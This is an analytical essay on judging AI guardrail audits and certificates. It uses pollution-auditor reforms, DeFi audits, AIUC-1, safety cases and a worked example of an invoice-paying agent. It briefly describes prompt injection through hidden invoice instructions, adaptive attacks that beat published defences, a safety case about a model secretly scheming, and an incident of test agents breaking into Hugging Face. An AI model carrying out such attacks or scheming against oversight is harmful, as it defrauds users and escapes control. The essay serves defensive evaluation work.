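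Under the old system, an auditor's report that a reading was within the limit was very weak evidence of compliance. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and made such reports fairly good evidence. The figures don't separate auditors who took a sample and hid the result from those who never took one. A reader of an audit report doesn't need to know which happened, because both make a violation more likely to pass.

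The false readings clustered just inside the limit. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of repeat checks fell in that range. A reading just inside the limit still counts as a pass and attracts less attention than a very good one. A buyer who sees many audit reports from one AI auditor could look for the same clustering just above the pass mark.

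Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, so the researchers could compare each firm's reports under the two. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a factory in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, factories in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extreme readings at the other factories account for part of that difference, and limiting the influence of those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. These had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened more than 70%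 of plants that exceeded the limit tenfold with closure or loss of utilities, but fewer than 10% of those slightly above it. If nobody acts on a bad report about an AI guardrail, making its auditors more honest may do little for safety.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee can keep it without doing better work unless someone checks, and checks are a weak threat if clients still reward leniency with repeat business. Reported pollution at the factories in the reformed system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised.

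The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the staff who repeated the readings might have started to collude with the auditors. Measuring a chemical in wastewater is also much easier than deciding whether a language-model filter has a serious flaw. Honest testers of an AI guardrail will therefore disagree more often, which would make it harder to tell a bad auditor from an unlucky one.

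### How much auditors lose when a client is hacked

A valuable reputation may not stop an auditor from favouring a paying client, though defenders of the usual arrangement argue that an auditor won't risk its reputation for one client's fee. Credit rating agencies had valuable reputations too, and the companies that issue debt usually pay for their own ratings. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

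Differences between companies can't explain the result, because both agencies rated the same ones. The agencies may have used different methods, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew with the money at stake. Griffin and Tang found similar evidence within a single agency. The agency's surveillance staff judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented rating team did, and the difference between the two judgements predicted later downgrades.

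Landsman and colleagues studied what happened to the business of six leading DeFi auditors after a client was hacked. Within three months of a hack, the auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share, about a fifth of the group's average share. They found no statistically significant loss after six or twelve months. Doubling the amount stolen increased the short-term loss by only about 0.2 points. Protocols that had used a leading firm before a hack were no more likely than others to switch auditors afterwards.

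With only six firms, these estimates are less certain than their standard errors suggest, and the lack of a significant loss after a year doesn't prove that the firms fully recovered. But a loss of this size would be a weak deterrent. If revenue follows market share, losing a fifth of it for three months costs a firm about 5% of a year's revenue. If the firm keeps quiet about a flaw that attackers have a one-in-five chance of exploiting, its expected loss is about 1% of a year's revenue, which is what a firm with a hundred clients earns from an average one. Keeping quiet would therefore be more profitable when the client pays more than average. This estimate leaves out lawsuits and the auditors' consciences, which may matter more.

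The market also can't punish dishonesty specifically, because depositors see only that an audited protocol lost money. The auditor may have hidden the flaw or missed it despite careful work, or the flaw may have been outside the audit's scope. In each case, the auditor can limit the damage to its reputation with good publicity. Landsman and colleagues describe how leading auditors responded to the theft of about $600 million from PolyNetwork, a service for moving assets between blockchains, in August 2021. CertiK published a detailed analysis within 48 hours, and its market share fell from about 35% to 25% before recovering. Hacken mostly reassured its clients in private, and its share fell from 15–20% to below 5%. Two firms are too few to establish that publicity made the difference, but if it did, clients were rewarding a good explanation of the theft more than good audits.

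Reputation probably restrains AI auditors even less at present, because an auditor loses no business over a failure that its client never discloses.

### AIUC as certifier and insurer

The AIUC-1 certification scheme has an unusual answer to this problem. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. Certification also gives access to the insurance AIUC sells for AI agents. The vendor chooses which accredited auditor collects the evidence and writes the report.

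Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. A demanding standard could discourage applicants, and AIUC could lose an insurance customer each time it refuses a certificate. Zeltser compares the arrangement to companies paying for credit ratings, a practice that helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business creates the opposite incentive, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC.

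That reply has some merit, because an insurer has to pay claims when a client's customers are robbed, whereas an ordinary auditor may lose a little business. But the incentive applies only to agents AIUC insures, harms the policy covers, and the part of each loss that AIUC doesn't pass on to other insurers. If a vendor gets the certificate but doesn't buy insurance, AIUC pays no claims after a false pass.

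An insurer also has to know how risky an agent is, but it can still profit from a risky one by charging more. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a good reason to measure risk accurately, but a weaker reason to refuse a certificate or publish what it measured. If AIUC charges some certified agents several times as much as others for the same cover, a buyer would learn more from the premium than from the certificate.

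Data could settle the disagreement. An outside tester could re-examine a random sample of certified agents and count the serious flaws that the original tests had missed or left out. If insurance keeps AIUC honest, those flaws should be rarer in the certified agents that AIUC insures than in those it doesn't. AIUC might insure only the agents it trusts most, which would produce the same difference without any extra care in certification. But then it would be certifying agents it was unwilling to insure, which buyers would also want to know.

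AIUC could already help by publishing how many applicants it rejects, how many certificates it withdraws after poor quarterly test results, and how much of the insured losses it bears itself. A low rejection rate would be hard to interpret, because AIUC helps applicants fix problems before the tests. A certificate that stayed valid after a serious failure in a quarterly test would be much clearer evidence for Korman's side.

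### The accord and the dispute at OpenAI

The White House accord commits six AI companies to outside assessment but, as Desai points out, doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The accord would allow a firm that helped design a company's safety controls to assess them. Desai's criticism is accurate, though stricter qualification rules might well bring business to Schellman, where Desai is chief executive. Schellman sells such assessments and was the first auditor that AIUC accredited.

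Independence also depends on how freely a company's employees can talk to the auditor, since they often know where the problems are. This was partly the issue in a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026, after the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in by its test agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

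Korbak says OpenAI told him, but never put in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, which it had not done. They add that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI models, and the letter states that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

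OpenAI disputes their account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Fortune, which published Forlini's article, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

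Outsiders can't settle this without the policies that applied at the time, the investigation's findings and the messages. Both sides could be partly right. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, so an employee could have broken a rule while trying to do what the job required. A company also has a legitimate interest in controlling what information it shares, even with an auditor.

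The effect on the remaining staff matters more to readers of a future audit of OpenAI than who was right. If employees can't tell which conversations with an auditor might get them fired, they will probably say less, and the auditor will miss more, even if it reports everything it finds. The three researchers say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak, but nobody has measured this.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That hasn't happened. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety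 researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment, but considers the four organisations credible and welcomes the work.

### Comparing the remedies

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that, in every audit market they knew of, companies hired their own auditors. The table compares the researchers' changes with two other remedies that people have proposed or started to use for AI.

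| Remedy | How it could lower f | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | The client can't shop for a lenient auditor | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package | The assigned auditor may not know the technology |
| Pooled fees | The fee doesn't depend on the result | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package | The auditor keeps the fee and skips the work |
| Repeat checks | Someone may expose a false report | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package, with signs of a separate effect | The second tester colludes or misses the same flaws |
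| Liability | The auditor pays part of the loss | Little direct evidence | Auditors protect themselves by narrowing the scope |
| Publication rights | The client can't bury a bad result | Too new to judge | An auditor who wants more work doesn't use them |

Repeat checks look like the most practical of these for AI guardrails, because a second tester can attack a copy of the agent without visiting a factory. Checking a fifth of the reports would catch frequent offenders. If an auditor files ten false reports and each has an independent 20% chance of being checked, there is an 89% chance that at least one is checked. The second tester has to write new attacks to keep the check independent of the first test. In Gujarat, auditors who had recently had a client checked reported more accurately even at factories outside the reformed system, which is tentative evidence that the checks had an effect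 separate from the other reforms.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for the largest AI companies. Few organisations have the skills to audit them, and an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for complicated clients. The six companies in the accord could pay into a common fund, and a body that none of them controls could choose the auditors. There are more vendors of business agents, so an insurer or a group of large customers could run a similar scheme for them.

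Liability gives auditors a direct reason to report what they find, but it could also lead them to check less. Suppose it lowers the chance that an auditor withholds a flaw it has found (f) from 0.3 to 0.1, but auditors respond by checking only 70% of the places where a flaw could lie, instead of all of them. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.7 to 2.3, so a pass would be weaker evidence than before. A liability rule therefore needs to include a minimum audit scope. The amount auditors must pay also matters. After the Euler theft, the reviewer Sherlock paid $4.5 million, about 2% of what the attacker took.

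OpenAI's new programme will be an early test of publication rights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what the organisation expects to publish from a six-week assessment and the conditions its staff will work under. These rights let an evaluator tell readers what it was not allowed to see. But OpenAI can still decide whom to invite back, so the evaluators have some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor whose client can replace it.

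A company that buys one invoice agent can ask for a contract that allows a repeat check, even though it can't set up a pool or change the law. It could hire its own tester to try new versions of a fifth of the audit's scenarios. If the tester quickly gets a payment through where the auditor reported no successful attacks, the company should also trust the auditor's other findings less. If the vendor refuses to allow the check, the company should assume a higher f.

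## Assessing one guardrail claim from start to finish

This section uses an invented case whose details resemble those of real products and audits. A wholesaler wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and sends payments through the company's bank. According to the vendor's brochure, its guardrail blocked 1,000 of 1,000 attacks and is independently certified.

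When the wholesaler asks for details, the vendor sends two documents. The first is a report on a 3 March test in which the vendor ran 50 fraudulent invoices with hidden instructions from a public collection, 20 times each. The second is an auditor's certificate for version 3.1 of the agent, although the vendor now sells version 3.4. The vendor chose and paid the auditor, who spent three weeks reviewing policies and rerunning the vendor's test but did not examine the bank connection or the screen where employees approve payments.

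### From the brochure to a probability

The wholesaler first defines a serious flaw as any that would let fraudsters take more than $50,000 in a year. The vendor measured how often the agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice, but a supplier who bills twice for one delivery can take money without hiding any instruction. According to *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud against agents that spend money, security benchmarks for agents generally measure whether someone manipulated the agent, and none of those the paper reviews measures whether someone improperly took money.

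A test described as covering banking may not involve any payments. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) evaluates a guardrail on banking and other conversations, but the agent had no working tools and so could not make payments. The paper states that its results do not measure how well the guardrail prevents unauthorised actions. The wholesaler therefore restates the brochure's claim to say that on 3 March, version 3.1 obeyed none of 1,000 instructions hidden in typed invoices.

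If the 1,000 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.3%. But each invoice was run 20 times, so the limit is about 0.9% if outcomes for the same invoice are weakly correlated (ρ = 0.1) and 3% if they are strongly correlated (ρ = 0.5). This vendor at least disclosed the number of runs. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about advanced AI models and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none with the information needed to correct for repeated runs.

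Nobody adapted the attacks to this guardrail, and adaptive attackers have beaten a dozen published defences that did well on static tests. The vendor adds that the agent obeyed 40% of the same instructions with the guardrail off, but that agent also had an older prompt, so the change of prompt may explain part of the difference. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) describes this problem in simulated markets where agents buy and sell. A guardrail's apparent benefit changed sharply, and became a harm for one size of model, once the agents with and without it used the same offer format and the same rule for choosing offers. The wholesaler guesses that the vendor's test would expose one serious flaw in five (s = 0.2).

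Next, the wholesaler traces the path from a fraudulent invoice to a payment. It marks the filter and the model "examined" and the approval screen and bank connection "not examined". These gaps matter because most recent thefts from audited DeFi protocols used routes that no audit had covered. The wholesaler estimates that half of the risk lies in the examined parts (c = 0.5), which is generous given the three later versions.

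The vendor chose and paid the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat when auditors there reported most violations as compliance. This auditor did list its exclusions, which is a good sign, so the wholesaler assumes it would withhold only one serious finding in ten (f = 0.1). Because the auditor reran the vendor's own attacks, the test and the certificate count as a single examination:

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 1.1.

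If the wholesaler thought the guardrail had a 50% chance of being sound before reading the brochure, the brochure should raise that to 52%.

Suppose the vendor then pays for a much better audit of version 3.4. The auditor plants ten serious flaws in a copy of the system. The testers know how the guardrail works, change their attacks as they go, and find eight of the flaws. The audit covers nearly the whole path to the money, and a second firm repeats a sample of the work. With c = 0.9, s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 and raises the wholesaler's confidence from 50% to 76%.

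### Which input matters most

All of these inputs are judgements, and even the measured one is imprecise. Finding eight of ten planted flaws is consistent with a true sensitivity of about 44% to 97%, which would put the final figure between 62% and 86%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. The calculation is more useful for showing which guess to investigate than for its final figure, so the table changes one input at a time.

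| Input | Weak and strong values | Weak evidence (52%) with only this input improved | Strong evidence (76%) with only this input weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (c) | 0.5 and 0.9 | 54% | 62% |
| Sensitivity (s) | 0.2 and 0.8 | 61% | 55% |
| Withheld-finding rate (f) | 0.1 and 0.05 | 52% | 74% |

Sensitivity matters most here, mainly because the wholesaler is least sure of it. Its two values differ by a factor of four, while those for coverage differ by less than a factor of two. The withheld-finding rate looks unimportant only because both of its values assume a fairly honest auditor. If the auditor withheld half of its serious findings, the strong evidence would support only 61%.

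Because the inputs are multiplied together, better testers add about 9 points of confidence when the audit covers half of the risk, but 21 points when it covers nine-tenths and the auditor is slightly more honest.

The brochure's evidence is so weak that a wholesaler's final opinion would depend almost entirely on their starting one. A wholesaler who began at 20% would end at 22%, and one who began at 80% would end at 81%. After the stronger examination, they would end at 44% and 93%, respectively.

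The confidence the wholesaler needs depends on the cost of each mistake. Under Kaur's rule, it should accept the guardrail if the odds that it is sound are at least the cost of trusting an unsound guardrail divided by the cost of rejecting a sound one. If those costs are $400,000 in stolen money and $20,000 in clerks' wages, the wholesaler needs odds of 20 to 1, or about 95%. Starting from even odds, c × s × (1 − f) must be at least 0.95, which is impossible for an examination that covers only 90% of the risk.

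Limiting the loss is more practical for the wholesaler than looking for a nearly perfect audit. If the bank enforces a monthly cap on payments to new accounts and this reduces the likely loss to $60,000, the wholesaler needs odds of only 3 to 1. The stronger examination just meets that standard, though the brochure still doesn't.

### Several audits are rarely independent

Now suppose the vendor has three certificates, each from an examination as good as the stronger one. Treating them as independent means multiplying the odds by 3.2 three times, which gives 97% confidence. But all three auditors left out the same tenth of the risk, and a flaw there would pass every time. Within the shared scope, each auditor has a 24% chance of missing or withholding a flaw. If the auditors worked independently, the chance that a flawed guardrail passes all three is

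0.1 + 0.9 × 0.24³ = 0.11,

so the likelihood ratio is about 9 and the confidence 90%. If they also used the same attacks and missed the same flaws, the extra certificates add nothing and the figure stays at 76%. Even a hundred audits with this scope could not raise the ratio above 10.

Counting audits can mislead even when one firm did them all. One of Trail of Bits' reviews of Balancer, in April 2021, covered a version that did not yet contain the flaw exploited in the 2025 theft.

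A study of AI graders measured how much shared errors reduce their independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per pair. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the same formula that corrects for repeated runs of one scenario, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

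Many of the sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, and recognising a wrongful payment may be easier. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found much the same on other tasks. Ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and choosing models from different families did not remove the shared errors. A vendor whose panel of AI graders unanimously found no failures should therefore get much less credit than the size of the panel suggests.

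### Failures that nobody published

A vendor can also commission several audits and show buyers only one that its guardrail passed. Suppose it hires three auditors, each as good as the stronger auditor and working within the same scope, and doesn't change the guardrail between audits. A flawed guardrail has a 32% chance of passing a single audit but about a 60% chance of passing at least one of the three. The likelihood ratio of the published pass falls from 3.2 to about 1.7, so the wholesaler's confidence should be 62% instead of 76%. With five audits, it should be 56%.

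This discount doesn't apply if the vendor fixed the flaw after each failure, but a buyer who doesn't know about the failures can't tell whether it did.

Drug research shows how large the effect can be, because American regulators see trials that journals never publish. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the regulator's records with journal articles for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. For one drug, vilazodone, doctors could read about two trials, both successful, while the regulator had also seen five that failed. Three of those five tested only lower doses, which may explain some of the failures, but doctors couldn't judge that without knowing about the trials.

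*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 antidepressant trials. The regulator considered half of them positive. Of the 77 that reached journals, about 80% looked positive, partly because ten negative trials became positive articles that left out unfavourable results or changed which result counted as the main one. A guardrail vendor could do the same by deciding, after seeing the results, to count only payments above $1,000 as failures.

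AI developers have had similar opportunities. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It reports that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score, and that Meta tested 27 versions leading up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with those companies. The ranking measures popularity rather than safety, but picking the best of 27 scores would inflate a safety result in the same way.

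Drug companies have to register their trials with the regulator in advance. A guardrail vendor could similarly publish its attacks, its definition of failure and its number of trials before a test begins. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls this practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. It also reports that changing only the scoring method could create or reverse an apparent finding.

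### Writing the argument down as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition is close to the UK Ministry of Defence's, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts for AI. The writer of a safety case states one main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and keeps dividing those until evidence can support each one directly. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step between claims.

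*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines the safeguards on an AI assistant that might help an amateur cause large-scale harm. A hypothetical developer pays skilled testers to get dangerous requests past the safeguards, records how long each success takes, and estimates how many amateurs would give up if faced with that much extra work. The argument also depends on claims that a test score doesn't establish, for instance that the testers are more capable than the amateurs and that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones in use.

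The wholesaler can adapt that structure. Its main claim is that fraud against the agent will cost less than $50,000 over the next year.

| Supporting claim | What the vendor has shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters can reach the money only through invoices | Nothing | A check of the bank credential and the list of approved accounts |
| The test invoices resemble the ones fraudsters will send | 50 typed invoices | Scans, duplicate bills and inflated prices |
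| The testers were at least as capable as the fraudsters | Nothing | Attackers who adapt |
| Version 3.4 is at least as safe as version 3.1 | Nothing | A list of changes and a new test |
| The grader noticed every wrongful payment | 1,000 verdicts of "safe" | The grader's score on known failures |
| Someone will stop a successful attack before losses reach $50,000 | Nothing | A payment limit and a tested alarm |
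| The guardrail will stay switched on | A line in the contract | Logs of who can turn it off |

When the argument is written this way, the certificate supports only a small part of it. For the claim about stopping an attack, the wholesaler can't simply copy Clymer and colleagues. The developer in their example keeps testing after launch and gives itself a month to respond to a new attack. In their simulation, a month is fast enough because an amateur needs a long time to do serious damage, and the risk crosses the limit only three months after the safeguards fail. They warn that the argument is hard to make when harm comes quickly, and a payments agent can send money away in seconds.

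Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in such an argument. They took a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component. The wholesaler's case also has seven parts, and if the wholesaler were 90% confident in each and the doubts were independent, its confidence in all seven would be about 48%.

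That figure depends heavily on how the doubts overlap. It could be as low as 30% if no two of the claims could fail together, or as high as 90% if they all failed in the same circumstances. Barrett and colleagues point out that real claims often share a budget and a team, so independence is a doubtful assumption. Multiplying also gives a case with more claims a lower score, even if the extra claims were hidden assumptions in the shorter one. A buyer therefore shouldn't use these scores to rank vendors, but they help to find the weakest claim. If the wholesaler is 50% confident that the testers were capable enough and 99% confident of everything else, more work on the other six claims would barely raise the overall score.

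Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six outsiders spent about four person-months reviewing it and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found no definition of "severe harm" and no clear account of where in Google the model would run. They also disputed a central claim, that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe damage. In 2012, a faulty software update cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, with no stealth involved. The wholesaler's case has the same gap, since it covers fraud but not an agent that pays the wrong people by mistake.

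The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the ability in real use. They decided against expressing this as likelihood ratios because the estimates were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The same objection applies equally to the 52% and 76% above. Those figures are reasonable for comparing the value of different evidence, but the wholesaler shouldn't report them to its board as measurements.

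DeepMind's critics could find these problems because the company had published its argument, which few vendors do. But a written case can become a formality. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that AI can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody responsible for the decision understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, predict what would happen if part of it failed, and state what they don't understand. Nobody has yet tested whether these checks work, but the wholesaler's finance director could reasonably try to explain the table above before signing the contract.

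### Wordings and the evidence they need

A vendor can usually be more confident of a weaker claim, so much of the disagreement about a guardrail disappears once the wording matches the evidence. The table lists possible wordings, roughly from easiest to hardest to support. The trial counts are Kaur's and assume 95% confidence and no failures.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Does the wholesaler's vendor have it? |
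|---|---|---|
| "Blocked these 1,000 attacks on 3 March" | The attacks, the version and a grader that recognises failures | Yes, if the grader is reliable |
| "Version 3.1 is certified" | A certificate with its criteria, scope and date | Yes, but it sells version 3.4 |
| "Lets through fewer than 1% of attacks like these" | About 300 independent trials | Only if repeated runs of an invoice are nearly independent |
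| "Lets through fewer than 0.1% of attacks like these" | About 3,000 independent trials | No |
| "Withstood skilled attackers" | Attackers who adapted, with their hours, their access and their success on planted flaws | No |
| "Keeps fraud losses below $50,000 a year" | A safety case that covers every route to the money, including a tested payment limit | No |
| "Cannot be bypassed" | A proof that covers every input and every route, and evidence that the real system matches the proof | No, and no vendor could have it for a filter built on a language model |

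The wholesaler can then send the vendor a short list of requests, starting with those whose answers could change its judgement most. The percentages show how far a bad answer would lower the 76% from the stronger examination.

1. Let a tester of our choice attack the version on sale, after trying the same methods on a copy with planted flaws. If the testing turns out to be as weak as the original test, confidence falls to 55%. Any successful theft would settle the matter.
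2. List every test and audit of this guardrail, including those that it failed or that you stopped early. If the pass was the best of five attempts on an unchanged product, confidence falls to 56%.
3. Send the full scope, the exclusions and a list of changes since the audit. If the audit covered only half of the risk, confidence falls to 62%.
4. Show us the parts of the auditor's contract that say who could edit the report or block its publication. Confidence falls to 74% if the auditor withholds one serious finding in ten, and to 61% if it withholds half.
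5. Send the result of every run, grouped by invoice, with the grader's score on known failures. This could move the ceiling on the failure rate from 0.3% to 3% or more, but it would say little about attackers who adapt.
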